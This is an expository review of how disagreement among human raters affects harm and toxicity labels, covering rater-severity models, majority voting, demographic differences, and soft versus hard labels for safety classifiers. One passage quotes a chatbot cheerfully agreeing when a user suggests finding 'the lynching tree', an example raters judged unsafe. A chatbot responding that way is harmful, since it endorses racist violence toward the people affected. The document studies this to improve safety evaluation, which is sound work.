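With a cut at 2, a majority vote labels the swearing harmful and the joke safe. Yet two of the three raters scored the joke as worse than the swearing, and its mean rating is higher (1.67 against 1.33). B's ranking of the two comments doesn't affect the vote because both of B's scores are below the cut.

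### Estimating and correcting for strictness

Exam boards have a similar problem when some examiners mark harder than others. They can use item response models, which estimate the quality of the work, the difficulty of the question and the strictness of the examiner together. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied such a model to the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 crowd workers in the United States rated 50,070 social media comments. Instead of asking only whether a comment was hate speech, they asked ten questions about matters such as respect, insult, dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For any two neighbouring answers, k − 1 and k, the model is

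log[P(answer k) / P(answer k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question (few comments reach the level of genocide), τₖ the difficulty of that step on the answer scale, and α the rater's "severity". The last term is confusing here. A severe examiner gives low marks, so a "severe" rater in this model is one who is reluctant to call things hateful. If a rater with α = 0 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, a rater with α = 1 chooses the higher one only 27% of the time when deciding between them.

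A rater may give low scores because they are reluctant to give high ones or because the comments they received were mild. To tell these explanations apart, Kennedy and colleagues gave each rater 26 comments, including six from a small shared reference set. They assigned the other 20 so that overlaps between raters linked everyone in one network. Each comment outside the reference set went to four raters.

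In this approach, the model requires each rater to be consistent, but raters don't have to agree with each other. A reluctant rater and a sensitive one should give different answers to the same comment. Agreement in the corpus was weak on all ten questions, yet Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94% for the comments' scores. That figure comes from the model, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

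High agreement can also mislead. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, asked nine language models the same questions. The models agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the steps between the five answer options were out of order in their responses, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate a higher level on the scale.

The correction mainly assumes that a rater's reluctance is the same for every comment. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls this potentially unrealistic and notes that models usually ignore the order in which raters see the items. The assumption fails if a rater grows tired or hardened after reading fifty threats.

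In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) estimated each rater's reluctance to choose more hateful answers separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people. They used 4,276 raters from the hate speech corpus who had seen both. For the median Black rater, the odds of a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Ratios varied widely within both groups, and most individual raters showed no statistically significant difference. Still, a single reluctance estimate per rater clearly misses part of the pattern. Sachdeva and colleagues call the pattern "sensitivity" because "bias" would imply a known correct answer.

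Whether the correction is legitimate depends on what the scores are for. Removing the constant gap between A and B helps a team rank comments, but it discards relevant information if the team wants to know how many people consider a joke harmful. B may have used low numbers out of habit or may believe that only threats do harm, and the model subtracts the same amount in both cases. The correction also removes the view of someone who consistently finds mild insults harmful.

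C's view can also disappear because the model places all comments on one line from supportive to genocidal, so a rater who orders them differently looks noisy. Mishra and colleagues make this objection to item response models generally, which is why their own model gives each rater a separate perceived severity. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, removed raters whose answers were much more or much less random than the model predicted, along with those who had extreme α values, finished too fast or failed other checks. This left 8,472 of the 11,143 raters. Many of those removed were probably careless, but a fit statistic can't distinguish a careless rater from a careful one with an unusual idea of harm, whereas repeat ratings could.

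A team loses the remaining raters' views if it keeps only θ and splits it at a cutoff, but it can preserve them by also keeping those raters' answers and α values. Kennedy and colleagues fed α into their classifier along with the text so that it could predict how a reluctant or a sensitive rater would answer.

Correction also can't determine where the cut should go. If every comment's θ rises by 1, every rater's α falls by 1, and the question and step terms rise by 2 in total, the model's predictions stay the same. The ratings therefore determine the distances between comments on the scale, but not the point at which harm begins.

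### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that dataset builders should decide in advance whether they want raters to give their own beliefs, as in a survey, or to apply one written rule whether or not they agree with it. They call the first kind of dataset descriptive and the second prescriptive. A researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs a descriptive dataset, and a company enforcing a content policy needs a prescriptive one.

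To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
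| Apply the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not improve agreement, and raters who had it disagreed about much the same posts as raters who gave their own opinion. So a dataset isn't prescriptive just because its form includes a definition of harm. The experiment tested only one set of guidelines on one set of posts, but the gap is large.

A majority vote means something different in each kind of dataset. When raters apply a written rule, a dissenting vote is probably a mistake or a sign that the rule has a gap. If the rule is clear, the majority vote usually gives the right label. When raters give their own beliefs, as in a descriptive dataset, neither side of a 60–40 split is mistaken, and the majority label records the more common opinion and discards the other. Civil Comments is closer to a descriptive dataset, since its definitions refer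 to whether a comment would make the rater leave a discussion. Its toxic label therefore records a small panel's opinion and doesn't show that a comment broke a rule.

Somebody has to choose the belief that a written rule imposes, and no rule covers every case. Agreement among raters doesn't prove that the rule captures harm because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, raters can all follow a flawed instruction in the same way. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item. If two raters cite different clauses, the builders know which part of the rule to clarify.

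### What raters write when they can comment

*Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments that the image raters had written in their own words. The form asked raters to score each image and to say whether it was biased, sexually explicit or violent, but many comments were about something else. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of these were about violent images, and the next largest share were about images that were not labelled harmful. An image can therefore be recorded as harmless under the form's categories even when the rater's comment calls it frightening.

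Several comments reveal causes of disagreement that can't be seen in the scores. One rater found an image "scary without knowing it is paint", which suggests that the image was ambiguous. Another wrote that "the image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is", although the instructions said to concentrate on the image. Two raters who agreed about both the image and the prompt could still give different scores if one of them took the prompt into account. Raters also sometimes treated technical faults as harm. One read a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another considered the distortion in a different image harmless.

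Raters also scored separately how harmful each image was to them and how harmful others would find it. On the scale from 0 to 4, White raters averaged 0.70 for themselves and 1.04 for others, while Black raters averaged 1.09 and 1.23. The gap between the groups was 0.39 points on the first question and 0.19 on the second. If the only question is "How harmful is this?", each rater must choose which of the two to answer, and that choice can change how far apart the groups appear.

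The comments are better evidence of which considerations exist than of how common they are, because a third of the 637 raters wrote none and 90 wrote more than 20 each. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to detect moral concerns in the comments, but it performed poorly on a test set, with F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.54. Their own reading of the comments is more convincing. They found, for example, that nudity often crowded out other concerns such as stereotyping, and they suggest asking for a primary and a secondary label so that raters also record the less obvious harm.

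## Whose judgments disappear under majority voting

Suppose a group makes up 20% of a rater pool, and all its members find a certain comment harmful while nobody else does. If a team draws five raters at random, a majority vote labels the comment harmful only when at least three of them belong to the group, which happens about 6% of the time. Requiring only two votes raises this to 26%, and requiring only one raises it to 67%. Even the single-vote rule misses the comment 33% of the time, because the panel includes nobody from the group.

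Adding raters makes the group's judgment even less likely to determine the label. With eleven raters, the chance that a majority calls the comment harmful falls to about 1%, because larger panels more reliably reflect the majority opinion, which here is that the comment is safe.

Lower thresholds give more power to careless raters too. Suppose each rater clicks "harmful" by mistake on 5% of harmless comments.

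| Votes needed out of five | Comment harmful to the whole group and nobody else | Comment harmful to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 6% labeled harmful | 0.1% labeled harmful |
| Two | 26% | 2% |
| One | 67% | 23% |

If 20 of 1,000 comments are harmful only to the group and the other 980 are harmless to everyone, the single-vote rule finds about 13 of the 20 but also labels about 220 harmless comments harmful. Requiring two votes finds about 5 and mislabels about 22, while requiring a majority finds about 1 and mislabels about 1. The rarer these harmful comments are, the more harmless ones a team mislabels for each harmful one it finds.

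A lower threshold can also work against the group. Suppose a comment contains a slur that the group's members have reclaimed and use among themselves. They find the comment harmless, while everyone else finds it harmful. A majority vote then labels it harmful 94% of the time, and the single-vote rule does so almost always. A team that wants to take account of the group's view in both situations has to know which raters belong to the group. But *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that more than half of the hate speech datasets it surveyed, 78 in all, report no rater demographics. Of the datasets surveyed, 48 use a simple majority rule and nine discard items on which raters disagree.

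### How well majority labels match individual raters

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared each rater's answers with the majority labels in eight yes/no tasks covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement. For disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 raters in the sentiment data. If anything, these figures overstate agreement, because each rater's own vote helped decide the majority label and the sentiment texts had only about four raters each.

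Some of these raters were probably careless, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also looked for differences between groups. They did this only for the sentiment data, where raters judged whether a text was positive, not whether it was harmful. Average agreement with the majority label was 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not statistically significant.

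The racial gap is about a fifth of the standard deviation within either group. The test for this gap has 2,387 degrees of freedom, more than the number of raters in the dataset, so either that figure is a misprint or some raters were counted more than once. The study gives good evidence that majority labels fit many individuals badly, but only weak evidence that they fit Black raters worse. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing every rater's answers and, where this can be done responsibly, information about the raters' backgrounds, which would let other researchers check for such gaps.

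### Predicting the view of the people a comment targets

A comment that insults Muslims may go to five raters, none of whom is Muslim. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge such a comment, because it affects them most and they probably know most about the harms their group faces. The researchers built a system to estimate how those members would rate it when few or none of them are on the panel.

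The system combines two models. One identifies the groups a text may harm. The other predicts the score from 0 to 4 that a person with a particular background and survey answers would give the text. Fleisig and colleagues trained the second model on the comments from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, whose raters had described themselves and their experience of toxic content online. Together, the models estimate the targeted group's ratings, which a team can compare with the majority label.

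A baseline model given only the text predicted the average score of targeted-group members with an error of 0.76 points. The combined system reduced this error to 0.59, but that is still more than half a step on a five-step scale, which is too large to settle the label of a comment near the severity cut. In a check of 100 comments, the first model identified exactly the right groups for 58% and at least some of them for 81%. The second model's predictions were among the least accurate for transgender raters, whose views matter a great deal when a comment targets transgender people.

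Fleisig and colleagues suggest using the system to find comments that need more ratings from a particular community or a decision by a human moderator. The system is accurate enough for this use, because wrongly predicting disagreement leads to an unnecessary check rather than directly to a wrong label. But comments on which it wrongly predicts agreement won't be checked.

### Chatbot conversations rated by large panels

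A panel of five usually has too few members of any group to show how that group differs from other raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity. They removed 19 for poor-quality work, and the remaining 104 all rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict "unsafe". A companion set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from raters in the United States and India.

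Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, single out a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters.

With those shares, a majority vote of five raters would label the conversation unsafe 84% of the time if all five were Black, 25% if all five were White, and 66% if they were drawn from the whole panel. The makeup of the pool matters even with unlimited raters. If a pool were 60% White and 12% Black, and each group judged as it did in this study, only 48% of raters would call the conversation unsafe, and the majority label would change to safe. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, and both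 groups are small, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

Recruiting a diverse panel doesn't protect minority views if the team then takes a majority vote. In 30% of the 350 conversations, the crowd's majority said "safe" and a trust and safety expert said "unsafe". The reverse happened in only 4%. But crowds are sometimes stricter. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 25% of the AI-generated images in the study were safe according to most trained raters but unsafe according to a diverse crowd. Many of these images involved stereotypes and bias, which the trained raters' policy may have covered poorly.

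Homan and colleagues combined both sets of conversations, with 101,286 ratings from 252 raters, to study the groups more systematically. Their multilevel models use a separate baseline for each conversation and each rater, and estimate the effects of demographic traits on top of these. Ethnicity alone had no clear effect for most groups, but it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Comparing all Asian raters with all White raters could miss both differences because they are in opposite directions.

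Some of these findings are fragile. The models have no term for country, so the result for South Asian women may partly reflect the raters recruited in India. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were about three times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe, but the study had only ten Indigenous raters, and the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times. Allowing traits to interact improved overall prediction only slightly. Its main benefit is revealing patterns that averages over larger groups hide, but those patterns then need testing with more people.

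Quality checks can remove minority views before anyone counts the votes. One reason Homan and colleagues flagged a rater for review was unusually frequent disagreement with other raters, which could indicate carelessness or a sincere minority opinion. They inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone. In the set of 350 conversations, they removed 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters and none of the 22 Latine raters, so the removal rates for Black and White raters were similar. The filter may still have removed sincere dissenters from either group, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from noise needs more work.

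### How much demographic traits explain

Demographic traits explained little of the variation in harm ratings in two 2026 studies. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight safety datasets with multilevel models. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation between raters by an average of only 5%. Adding each rater's cultural zone, a group of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, reduced it by about another 5%. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that demographic and psychological traits explained 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% with interactions.

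Demographic traits are also poor predictors of how a particular person will rate something. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings in five tasks, including the safety ratings of the 350 chatbot conversations. For raters who had appeared in training, giving the model their age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it an arbitrary ID number for each rater helped much more. Demographics barely helped with new raters. The improvement for familiar raters came mainly from those with a unique combination of traits, so the model was using the traits to identify individuals.

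This is consistent with evidence that groups differ on average. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black raters scored the same Reddit comments as significantly more offensive than other racial groups did. Orlikowski and colleagues used the same dataset and still could not predict new raters' scores from their demographics. Group averages can differ even when scores vary so much within each group that membership is a poor predictor of any one person's score. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that a group's average applies to its individual members.

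Fleisig and colleagues did find that demographics helped. Adding them cut the error in predicting individual scores from 0.88 to 0.79, while adding ID numbers instead raised it to 0.92. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* used a sample of the same dataset and found that adding demographics to ID numbers did not improve predictions, so the choice of dataset can't explain the conflict. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their text-based model made poor use of ID numbers because they have no meaning as words.

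Their more detailed results also weaken the case for predicting ratings from demographics. A model given only the rater's race had an error of 0.88, the same as the model with no information about the rater. The most useful single fact was whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem, and even that only reduced the error to 0.87. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) also found that demographics add little when a model already has a rater's survey answers and past ratings. For predicting individuals' ratings, it is better to collect their attitudes and rating history than their demographics.

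But predicting how individuals rate comments is a different task from finding the comments on which groups disagree. The models behind the 5% figures shift each group's ratings by a fixed amount across all items, so they mostly measure whether one group is stricter overall. They largely miss cases where a group rates most comments like everyone else but differs sharply on comments about itself. *Who and What?* (2026) therefore studies features of the rater together with features of the text.

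### Why small average differences can flip labels

Suppose two groups give identical ratings to 95 of 100 comments. On each of the other five, 10% of one group and 80% of the other rate the comment harmful. The average gap over all 100 comments is only 3.5 percentage points, but the groups' majority labels differ on all five.

Labels can also flip when the difference is the same for every item. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic size for such a difference, using the DIVE images from the previous section. The probability that a Black rater would score an image as more harmful than a White rater would was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

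If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a probability of 0.57 would correspond to a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. An image that 10% of White raters place above the severity cut would then be placed above it by 15% of Black raters, and both majorities would call it safe. The majority label would flip for images that between 40% and 50% of White raters place above the cut. At 45%, for example, the share of Black raters would be 55%. The number of flipped labels depends on how many items lie in that range, and disagreement often concentrates at a boundary. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive.

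Rastogi and colleagues looked for flipped labels directly. Their 637 raters were spread almost evenly over the 30 demographic groups, and each rated about 50 of the 1,000 images. For each image, Rastogi and colleagues simulated two labels by drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaging each set and applying a threshold. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images that the group flagged as unsafe and the others passed as safe in at least half of the runs. Of the 450 images chosen to test for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (5% to 6%) that the other raters passed, even though these groups' average differences look small.

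Two features of the study make that figure uncertain. The researchers favoured images on which trained raters had disagreed, so flips are probably rarer in an ordinary dataset. Each image also had only about 32 ratings, or roughly six from each ethnic group, and repeatedly drawing five of those six shows little about how six other people would have rated the image. A team could test this by shuffling the group labels among raters and counting how many flips still appear.

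Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often this happens across cultures. They divided countries into four groups by whether their values are more traditional or secular, and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if the majority of exactly one group would probably find it unsafe. In four of the larger datasets, including DIVE and the 990 chatbot conversations, 11% to 14% of items met this definition.

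These estimates are probably too high as a measure of serious harm. In most of the datasets, Saakyan and colleagues used the lowest possible severity threshold, counting any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe. They also accepted groups with as few as three raters for an item. Under their formula, two "unsafe" votes out of three give a 69% probability that most of the group finds the item unsafe. The method only requires a probability above 50%, so those two votes are enough to classify the item as culturally sensitive if the other groups clearly find it safe. Raising the required probability to 70% excludes such cases and lowers the overall rate to about 3%. This is a more cautious estimate, but in a dataset of 100,000 items it would still mean thousands of labels that depend on who was asked.

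### When a minority view should change the label

Finding that a group disagrees doesn't settle what the label should be, as two comments in Saakyan and colleagues' study show. One calls the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asks how long it will take to "wise up". All five raters from countries with traditional, self-expressive values found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The other congratulates Uganda on "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it harmful, but only one of five from countries with secular, survival-oriented values did.

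A rule that labels an item harmful whenever one group objects would block both comments. Many people would want the second blocked but would defend harsh criticism of a church. The rule would also let a group hostile to gay people block harmless posts about same-sex couples by calling them offensive. A majority vote prevents this when the hostile group is small, but not when it is the majority.

Giving extra weight to the judgments of the people a comment targets helps with some of these cases. Gay people's views would count for more on the comment about Uganda, and objections to posts about same-sex couples from people the posts don't target would get no extra weight. The comment about the Church is harder, because its target is an institution and Catholics may disagree about whether an attack on the Church is an attack on them. Members of a targeted group can also misread a comment, like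 any other rater, so their objection is a good reason to review the label and ask for explanations, but it shouldn't change the label automatically.

Judgments can also differ by age within a targeted group. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27, but only 1.06 for Black raters aged 44 and over. A panel of older Black raters might therefore miss a view that many younger Black people share.

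The categories can combine quite different people. The DIVE study counted Middle Eastern raters as East Asian and Southeast Asian raters as South Asian to fill its groups. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed to see harmful content. The people most upset by such images are less likely to agree to that, so even a well-balanced panel may underestimate how harmful the images are to the wider community. Three people recruited this way can alert a team to a problem but can't speak for their community, which didn't choose them.

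Asking raters to imagine how others would react only partly substitutes for including those others. In the DIVE data, the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater fell from 0.57 to 0.53 when the question was about harm to other people. Wang and colleagues found that White raters expected others to perceive more harm than they did themselves, and that their average estimate came close to the harm Black raters reported for themselves. But because each image is labeled individually, similar averages don't mean that White raters picked out the same images.

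### The burden on raters from targeted groups

Putting more members of a small group on every panel means that each member rates more comments. Suppose 100 raters, 20 of them from the group, label 1,000 comments with five ratings each. With random assignment, everyone rates 50 comments. If every comment needs three raters from the group, each member rates 150 and everyone else rates 25. If only five of the 100 raters are from the group, each of them rates 600.

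Sending the group only comments that target it would reduce the number its members read, but nearly all of those comments would be possible attacks on them. The work can also take a long time, as raters of the 350 chatbot conversations typically spent about two minutes on each, or nearly twelve hours in total, reading attempts to make a chatbot say something unsafe.

To protect raters, the DIVE study showed them only the text prompt at first and let them skip the image or leave the study at any time. The form also directed them to resources on psychological wellbeing. They received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average. But the quality checks put some pressure on raters to write optional comments, because those who wrote fewer than two could be flagged for possible low effort. A rater upset by the images might have good reason not to describe them.

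Collecting demographic data also puts raters' privacy at risk, because a detailed profile of ethnicity, sexuality, religion and education may identify a person even without a name. Fleisig and colleagues warn that where a group faces serious persecution, it may be unsafe for its members to identify themselves. The groups with most reason to report harm may therefore be missing from the data. In Fleisig and colleagues' experiments, a model given only a rater's race, use of social media and opinion about toxic posts predicted individual scores as well as one given full demographic information. Teams can therefore collect less information if they only want to predict scores, but they still need to know who belongs to a group if they want to count its members' votes separately.

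Software could reduce the number of items that members of a group have to read. Saakyan and colleagues trained two small language models to distinguish culturally sensitive items from items that every cultural group considered safe. The better one reached an F1 score of 0.72 on a balanced test set, where calling every item sensitive would score about 0.67. Because this gain is small, a team using such a model should also send group members a random sample of the items it does not flag. Saakyan and colleagues also tried to replace the human raters with language models that predicted each cultural group's verdict. On the only dataset in that test with ratings from all four groups, none of the four models consistently beat answering "unsafe" every time.

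## What safety classifiers learn from hard and soft labels

A classifier trained on majority votes learns to predict the majority vote of a panel rather than the share of people who will object. If 60% of readers find a comment harmful, most members of a large panel will almost always vote "harmful", so the classifier should score the comment close to 1. A classifier trained on vote shares should score it 0.6. The scores differ because training minimises a different quantity in each case.

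### What training rewards

For each comment, the classifier outputs a score q between 0 and 1, and training compares it with a target t. The target is 0 or 1 for a hard label and the vote share for a soft label. The usual penalty for a mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[t log q + (1 − t) log(1 − q)]

Cross-entropy loss is largest for confident mistakes. If the target is 1, the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for a score of 0.5 and 4.6 for a score of 0.01.

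Comments that look alike to the classifier get the same score, even if their labels differ. If T is the average target in such a group, the group's average loss is the formula above with T in place of t. It is lowest where its slope is zero:

−T/q + (1 − T)/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = T

The best score for a comment is therefore the average target of the comments that look like it. With soft labels, it is the expected share of raters who see harm. With hard labels, it is the fraction of those comments labeled harmful, which is the probability that the share of a panel's raters who see harm reaches the agreement threshold.

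The table gives the best score for each kind of label, assuming independent raters and a majority vote.

| Share of all raters who see harm | Soft label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Under the tie rule in Civil Comments, a comment that 40% of raters would call toxic has a 52% chance of being labeled toxic by four raters. Even a perfectly trained classifier would therefore score it 0.52, just above a decision threshold of 0.5.

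If each comment is labeled by one randomly chosen rater, the chance that its label is "harmful" equals the share of raters who would call it harmful. The best score for a classifier to give is therefore that share, just as it is with soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) applies this in a training method that randomly draws one of the collected votes for each item at the start of every pass through the data. On a set of images, this worked better than training on the shares when each image had only a few votes, and equally well when it had many. Using 0s and 1s as targets does no harm in itself, but information is lost when the votes are combined into a majority label before training.

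Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) worked out the consequences for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of a text to get the log-odds of harm, in *How many labelers do you have?*. Training on every individual rating recovers the correct log-odds, while training on majority votes gets the features' relative weights right but inflates the log-odds by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of raters. Once panels are large, quadrupling the raters roughly doubles the log-odds, which would raise a predicted probability of harm from 0.75 to 0.90.

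They also found that if the assumed formula for how raters respond to a text is wrong, extra raters stop improving the yes/no boundary of a classifier trained on all the ratings, but keep improving that of a classifier trained on majority votes. A team that only needs the more popular verdict and can't model its raters well may therefore do better with hard labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels more generally, on the grounds that a classifier already outputs a set of probabilities and so should be trained on one.

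Cheng, Asi and Duchi assume that all raters lean towards the same label on any given item and differ only in how reliably they choose it. Their robustness result therefore covers careless raters, but not a strict and a lenient rater who each answer consistently and disagree about what is harmful.

### Moving the decision threshold afterwards

Suppose a company has a classifier trained on the majority votes of 101 raters and decides to block only comments that at least 90% of readers find harmful. It needs to separate comments that 60% of readers find harmful from those that 95% do, but both kinds should score 0.98 or more. A threshold such as 0.999 would work in theory, but the training data contain very little evidence for such a fine distinction. About two in 100 of the 60% comments are labeled safe, and practically none of the 95% comments are.

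Labels from panels of three preserve much more information about the size of the majority, because 35 in 100 of the 60% comments are labeled safe. The best scores are 0.65 and 0.99, and the company could approximate its 90% rule by setting the decision threshold at 0.97. Labels from larger panels are more reliable, but they preserve less of the difference between a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one.

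Even a very precise classifier can end up with comments in the wrong order. Take two groups of comments, each of which looks uniform to the classifier:

- **Group X.** Exactly 55% of readers find every comment harmful.
- **Group Y.** Four in five comments are sincere threats that 95% of readers find harmful, and the rest are jokes that only 10% find harmful.

With soft labels, the best scores are 0.55 for X and 0.78 for Y. With hard labels from very large panels, they are 1.0 for X and 0.8 for Y, so any decision threshold that blocks Y also blocks X, even though far more readers object to a typical comment in Y. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it preserves their order. Hard labels from panels of three would give 0.57 for X and 0.80 for Y, which is the right order.

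Soft labels can also lose distinctions that annotators made. The Civil Comments fractions count "toxic" and "very toxic" votes alike, so a classifier trained on them can't learn to separate the two, whatever its decision threshold.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues tested how much this matters on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labeled hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on almost half of the posts. The researchers trained three classifiers based on the language model BERT. One learned from majority votes, another learned from vote shares, and the third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged those outputs. The table gives their accuracy on 1,892 test posts, measured against the majority label for all three.

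| | Majority votes | Vote shares | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Posts on which raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts with no "normal" vote | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean confidence when wrong on disputed posts with no "normal" vote | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

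Accuracy fell by 22 to 28 percentage points on disputed posts, and neither alternative to majority votes reduced the drop. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training cannot recover the information lost in majority voting, so dataset builders have to change how they collect ratings.

The results don't support such a broad conclusion, because success is scored against the majority label itself. Suppose a share p of all raters would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. The chance of a 2–1 vote for "hateful" is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance of a 2–1 vote for "offensive" is 3p(1 − p)². Among posts that split 2–1, the majority label is therefore "hateful" with probability p. If p is 0.6, a classifier that always predicted the more popular view among all raters would still be marked wrong on 40% of these posts.

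An accuracy of 58% could therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it, depending on how evenly the wider population splits. The classifiers did make some clear mistakes. On disputed posts, the one trained on majority votes matched the majority 58% of the time and the outvoted rater 29% of the time, so about 13% of its answers were labels that none of the three raters had chosen. Accuracy is also a poor test of soft labels, because they are meant to make scores match vote shares, and the study didn't measure how well they did.

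The confidence figures are more informative, but confidence on errors can mislead unless it is compared with accuracy. A classifier that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is well calibrated, yet its mean confidence on errors is also 70%. On disputed posts with no "normal" vote, the majority-vote classifier was right 59.5% of the time, and its mean confidence on errors was 71.0%. Since classifiers are usually at least as confident when they are right, it was probably overconfident by 11 points or more. The same comparison gives about 4 points for the classifier trained on vote shares.

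To find out why raters disagreed, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that raters had marked as reasons for their labels. For each pair of raters, they divided the number of words both had marked by the number at least one had marked. This overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some pairs marked identical words and still disagreed. The researchers take this as a sign that raters read the same content but apply different thresholds for hate.

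That is a reasonable reading, but an ambiguous slur or a careless click could produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to tell these cases apart. The abstract on the conference website is less cautious and attributes the disagreement to different values about where hate begins.

Raters who disagree about whether a post is hateful or offensive can still agree that it is harmful. Of the 950 disputed test posts, 405 had only "hateful" and "offensive" votes, so merging those two categories into "harmful" removes the disagreement. The other 545 had at least one "normal" vote alongside a harmful one, so either binary label contradicts at least one rater.

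Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the hateful/offensive choice with a graded scale, such as 1 to 5, and predict that this would lower disagreement. If disagreement means that raters give different answers, a graded scale may not lower it, because more steps give raters more ways to differ.

### Comparing confidence with what people think

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary of any mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

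ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. If one bin has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.15. If a second bin has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65 and 60 are correct, its gap is 0.05, and the ECE over both bins is 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 8% of comments are toxic, a classifier that labels every comment safe with 92% confidence has an ECE of zero but detects none of the toxic ones.

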